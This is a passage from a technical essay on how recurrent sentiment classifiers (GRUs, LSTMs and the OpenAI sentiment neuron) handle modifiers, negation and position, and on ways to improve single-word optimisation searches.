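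For each modifier, they then estimated how it changes the effect of 100 positive and 100 negative words, and plotted the 200 numbers as a "barcode". For "the", all the numbers are near zero. "Extremely" makes positive words more positive and negative words more negative, while "not" makes positive words less positive and negative words less negative. A nearest-word list doesn't show these interactions because it describes only one vector.

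Two directions at right angles to the line accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variation among the states after modifiers. The average time constant was 2.6 words along one and 4.3 along the other. After ten more words, about 2 per cent of a deflection remains in the faster direction and about 10 per cent in the slower one. The network's response to "stars" depends mainly on the faster direction, and the modifiers "zero" and "five" act only there. Such a short-lived effect suits phrases like "zero stars", where the number and the noun are next to each other. A study of ratings that searches over single words can find "8/10" as a token but will miss "five stars".

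Removing these directions from the state at every step lowered accuracy about as much as shuffling the words did, while removing random directions had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the GRU uses the sideways deflections and doesn't merely produce them. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo repeated the main analyses, but not this test, on an LSTM trained on the same reviews and got very similar results.

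They also checked how much accuracy these effects explain by adding them to a bag-of-words model.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| Bag of words with modifiers | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| The same, with extra weight at the start and end of a review | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the most elaborate version recovers about 90 per cent of the GRU's advantage over the plain bag of words. On the film reviews, it recovers only about 60 per cent of the LSTM's advantage, which suggests the LSTM may also use context in ways this version does not capture. This LSTM is nearly 5 points more accurate on the IMDB reviews than the one in the 2019 paper, which does not beat the bag of words. How much an LSTM uses context in film reviews therefore seems to vary between trained networks.

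Intensifiers are more likely to appear in an optimised phrase from a real network than in one from the made-up language, because their effect lasts for several words. Suppose "extremely" strengthens the next word by 50 per cent and its effect then fades at the slower of the two rates. At the start of a five-word phrase, it would add about as much as 1.5 of the words it strengthens, which is more than the single word it replaces would add. Negation still offers no advantage when positive words are available.

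#### The start and end of a text

A one-word input is both the first and the last word of its text, and words in both positions affect the score differently from words in the middle. The GRU's learned initial state lay well off the line, where it had the same effect as "extremely" on the words that followed. Each positive or negative word also moves the score at first by more than its lasting effect, and the excess takes about 50 words to fade, so words near the end of a review count for more than those in the middle.

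Both effects are small in whole reviews. Removing the initial emphasis lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, and adding 50 blank tokens at the end, so that the excess could fade, lowered it by 0.05 points. But both act at full strength in a one-word search, which may therefore favour words with a large temporary effect over words with a larger lasting one. Running the network over 50 blank tokens after the optimised word and maximising the final score would remove the temporary effect. It isn't clear whether an LSTM whose memory starts at zero, like the one in Lopes's search, also emphasises its first words.

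### How much of an early word remains

In *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis* (2018), Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues measured memory in an LSTM language model trained on newspaper text. They computed the gradient of the cell state with respect to the embedding of a word some number of steps earlier, and averaged the resulting matrices over the text. They then used singular value decomposition to find which directions in the embedding space affect the state most, and how strongly.

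The total strength dropped sharply over the first five words or so, but some remained after more than 20. The strongest direction faded more slowly than the rest. At a delay of 29 words, it made up 16 per cent of the total in a model that had learned its own embeddings and 50 per cent in a model with embeddings from a larger text collection. The memory becomes more selective with time, which fits a network with one pattern that fades slowly and many that fade quickly.

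This model predicted the next word, a task in which grammar matters more than opinion. Pronouns affected its state most strongly, and adverbs, conjunctions and prepositions least. A sentiment classifier would probably show a different order. The averaging may also hide effects that depend on context. If a word raises a cell's value in half its contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average slope is zero.

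The method would be more informative on a sentiment LSTM. Verwimp and colleagues tracked grammatical number by subtracting the average embedding of plural nouns from that of singular nouns and measuring how strongly this difference affected later states. One could do the same with the difference between words of praise and words of blame. One could also test how much of an optimised vector still affects the state after 20 words. A vector that scores highly when it comes last might have almost no effect when many words follow it.

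### Negated words under relevance propagation

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, used an attribution method that can give the same word opposite signs in different sentences. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score for one class and passes it back through the network, splitting it at each sum in proportion to what each part contributed. If z_i · w_ij is the part of z_j that came from unit i, then unit i receives

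R_i←j = (z_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j

where R_j is the relevance of z_j. (The full rule adds a small constant so that the division can't fail.) An LSTM also multiplies gates by other values. There, Arras and colleagues give all the relevance to the other value and none to the gate, since the gate has already had its effect by making that value larger or smaller.

They applied the method to a bidirectional LSTM that sorts film-review sentences into five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive". The word "not" counted against the class "very negative" in "not horrible, just horribly mediocre", but the negation in "is n't funny" counted in favour of that class. A one-word search gives "not" a single score, which can't be right for both sentences.

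Word deletion experiments support these relevance scores. Arras and colleagues took sentences that the LSTM had classified correctly and deleted up to five words from each, starting with the most relevant. Accuracy fell faster than when they chose words by squared gradients or at random. For misclassified sentences, they started with the words that counted most against the correct class, and accuracy rose fastest with relevance propagation. Squared gradients did worse than random choice on these sentences, because the lowest squared gradients belong to words with no influence.

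The scores for negation still need some caution. Much of the effect of "not" may go through the gates, which receive no relevance, so the method assigns that part to the words that "not" modifies. The backward half of the network also reads "horrible" before "not", so the sign of the score for "not" may come from there, and an LSTM that reads in one direction may behave differently. The splitting rule can also produce extreme values when two contributions nearly cancel, which is most likely in contrasts and negations. For example, if 0.45 of old memory and −0.48 of new material add up to −0.03, they receive about −15 and 16 times the relevance of the total.

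Arras and colleagues also found that most of the relevance lay in the second half of long sentences, even though this LSTM processes text in both directions. They suggest that reviewers tend to put their verdict last. If so, the network's emphasis on the end reflects how the reviews are written. A one-word search can't detect this emphasis.

### The sentiment neuron

If a network keeps a running total, a single unit might hold it. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), from OpenAI, reported such a unit in a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current input also changes how the network uses its previous hidden state. The network had 4,096 units and learned to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels.

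They then trained a linear classifier on the network's final state, with a penalty that favours using few units, and noticed that one unit had an unusually large weight. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. When they held the unit at 1 during text generation, the network generated positive reviews. Holding it at −1 produced mostly negative reviews, though some still contained praise.

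OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) shows that the unit responds to more than emotionally charged words. In "about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", its value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral. A search over single words would miss the second fall.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest disputed how much depends on this unit. Using the same network, they retrained the classifier without the unit and with the unit alone.

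| Units available to the classifier | Stanford sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by half a percentage point on the IMDB reviews and did not lower it on the sentences. Most of the 1,000 classifiers trained on the sentences, each using 100 randomly chosen units, did better than the sentiment unit alone.

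These results refute the claim that nearly all of the network's information about sentiment is in one unit. They don't show that the network could do without the unit, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier. It was still active while the network read the reviews, so the other units could receive its value at every step. Holding the unit constant during reading and then classifying would be a stronger test. The comparison with 100 random units also counts less against the unit's importance than it seems to, since it is still remarkable that one unit nearly matches 100.

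A line attractor, which stores a running total as a position along a line in the space of hidden units, would explain both sets of results. The line can point in any direction, so every unit that isn't at right angles to it carries a noisy copy of the total. Suppose the sentiment unit's copy has random errors of typical size 0.5 and the copies in 100 other units have errors of size 3. If the errors are independent, averaging the 100 copies reduces the error to 3/√100, or 0.3, which is smaller than the sentiment unit's error. No one has shown that this network has a line attractor, so this is only a plausible explanation.

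#### What this means for maximising one unit

Gradient ascent on one unit finds inputs that raise that unit's activation. If the unit holds a clean copy of the running total, the result should be praise. If the copy is noisy, ascent can also raise the activation through the part unrelated to sentiment, which may be easier. The optimised input would then be accurate evidence of what the unit responds to, but not useful evidence of how the network judges reviews. One can check for this by recording the classifier's score along with the unit's activation. To study the running total itself, maximising the score or the state's position along the line makes more sense than relying on one unit to represent it.

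A network can track sentiment even if a search finds no single unit for it, because the total may be spread over hundreds of units. Even when a sentiment unit exists, its sign is arbitrary. In Donnelly and Roegiest's retrained copy of the network, the unit had the opposite sign from the original, so maximising it should produce negative text.

It also matters when the unit is read. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each test sentence, and the classifier that uses all units in the final state fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent accuracy. On the much longer IMDB reviews, its accuracy fell only to 91.16 per cent with one added word, but to 50.30 with ten. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text was hardly affected, at 89.13 per cent on the sentences and 89.73 on the reviews with ten added words. A search that maximises a unit's final value will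 therefore tend to put the words that raise it most at the end. Maximising the unit's average over all positions would favour inputs that keep it high throughout, which is closer to what happens in a favourable review.

### Optimising a word after a fixed prefix

A small change to the search would make it possible to examine context. One would run the frozen LSTM over a chosen prefix, such as "not", save the cell state and hidden state, and optimise the next word's vector from those states instead of from an empty memory.

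For a first-layer unit, the saved hidden state acts like a change to the biases of the gates and the candidate, and the saved cell value lets the forget gate affect the unit's output. The weight rows stay the same, so the prefix changes only the proportions in which ascent combines them. Comparing the optimised vectors after "the" and after "not" would show which gates the prefix had opened or closed.

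Maximising the score after "not" won't necessarily produce a negative word, because "not" may weaken praise without reversing it.

| Next word | Change in score after "the" | Change in score after "not" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | +1.5 | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| "film" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "terrible" | −2.0 | −0.9 | +1.1 |

The best word after "not" is still "great", so the plain search would again miss the negation. The target should be the difference between the two changes:

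D(w) = [s(not, w) − s(not)] − [s(the, w) − s(the)]

where s(not, w) is the score after "not" followed by w. Subtracting s(not) and s(the) removes the prefixes' own effects. Here the highest D belongs to "terrible", which shows that "not" has made a bad word less bad. Inserting neutral words between "not" and w would show how quickly the effect wears off.

Nobody seems to have published such a search on an LSTM sentiment classifier. Lopes planned something similar but reports no results. Bäuerle and Wexler optimised a single word in a fixed context, as did Baeumel and colleagues, but both studies used BERT and neurons not chosen for sentiment. Wallace and colleagues placed their triggers before fixed text, but a trigger could succeed by adding its own sentiment, without changing how the later words affect the prediction.

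The barcodes come closest, because each value for a probe word is a linear estimate of nearly the same difference as D, with a point on the line in place of "the". But they cover only the 200 words with the largest weights in a bag-of-words model, out of a vocabulary of 90,000. A search over the whole vocabulary could also find words that are neutral by themselves and matter only after a certain prefix, such as, perhaps, "stars" after "zero".

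Searching for a single word to follow a prefix doesn't require gradients. Trying all 25,000 words in Lopes's vocabulary after each of two prefixes takes about 50,000 LSTM steps, twice as many as his one-word corpus search.

The same calculation could test one explanation for the misclassified *Toy Story 4* review. One would compare the effect of "4" with that of "3", "8" and "four", first after "Toy Story" and then after "the". If "4" lowers the score by about as much after "Toy Story" as after "the", the LSTM isn't using the title to interpret the number.
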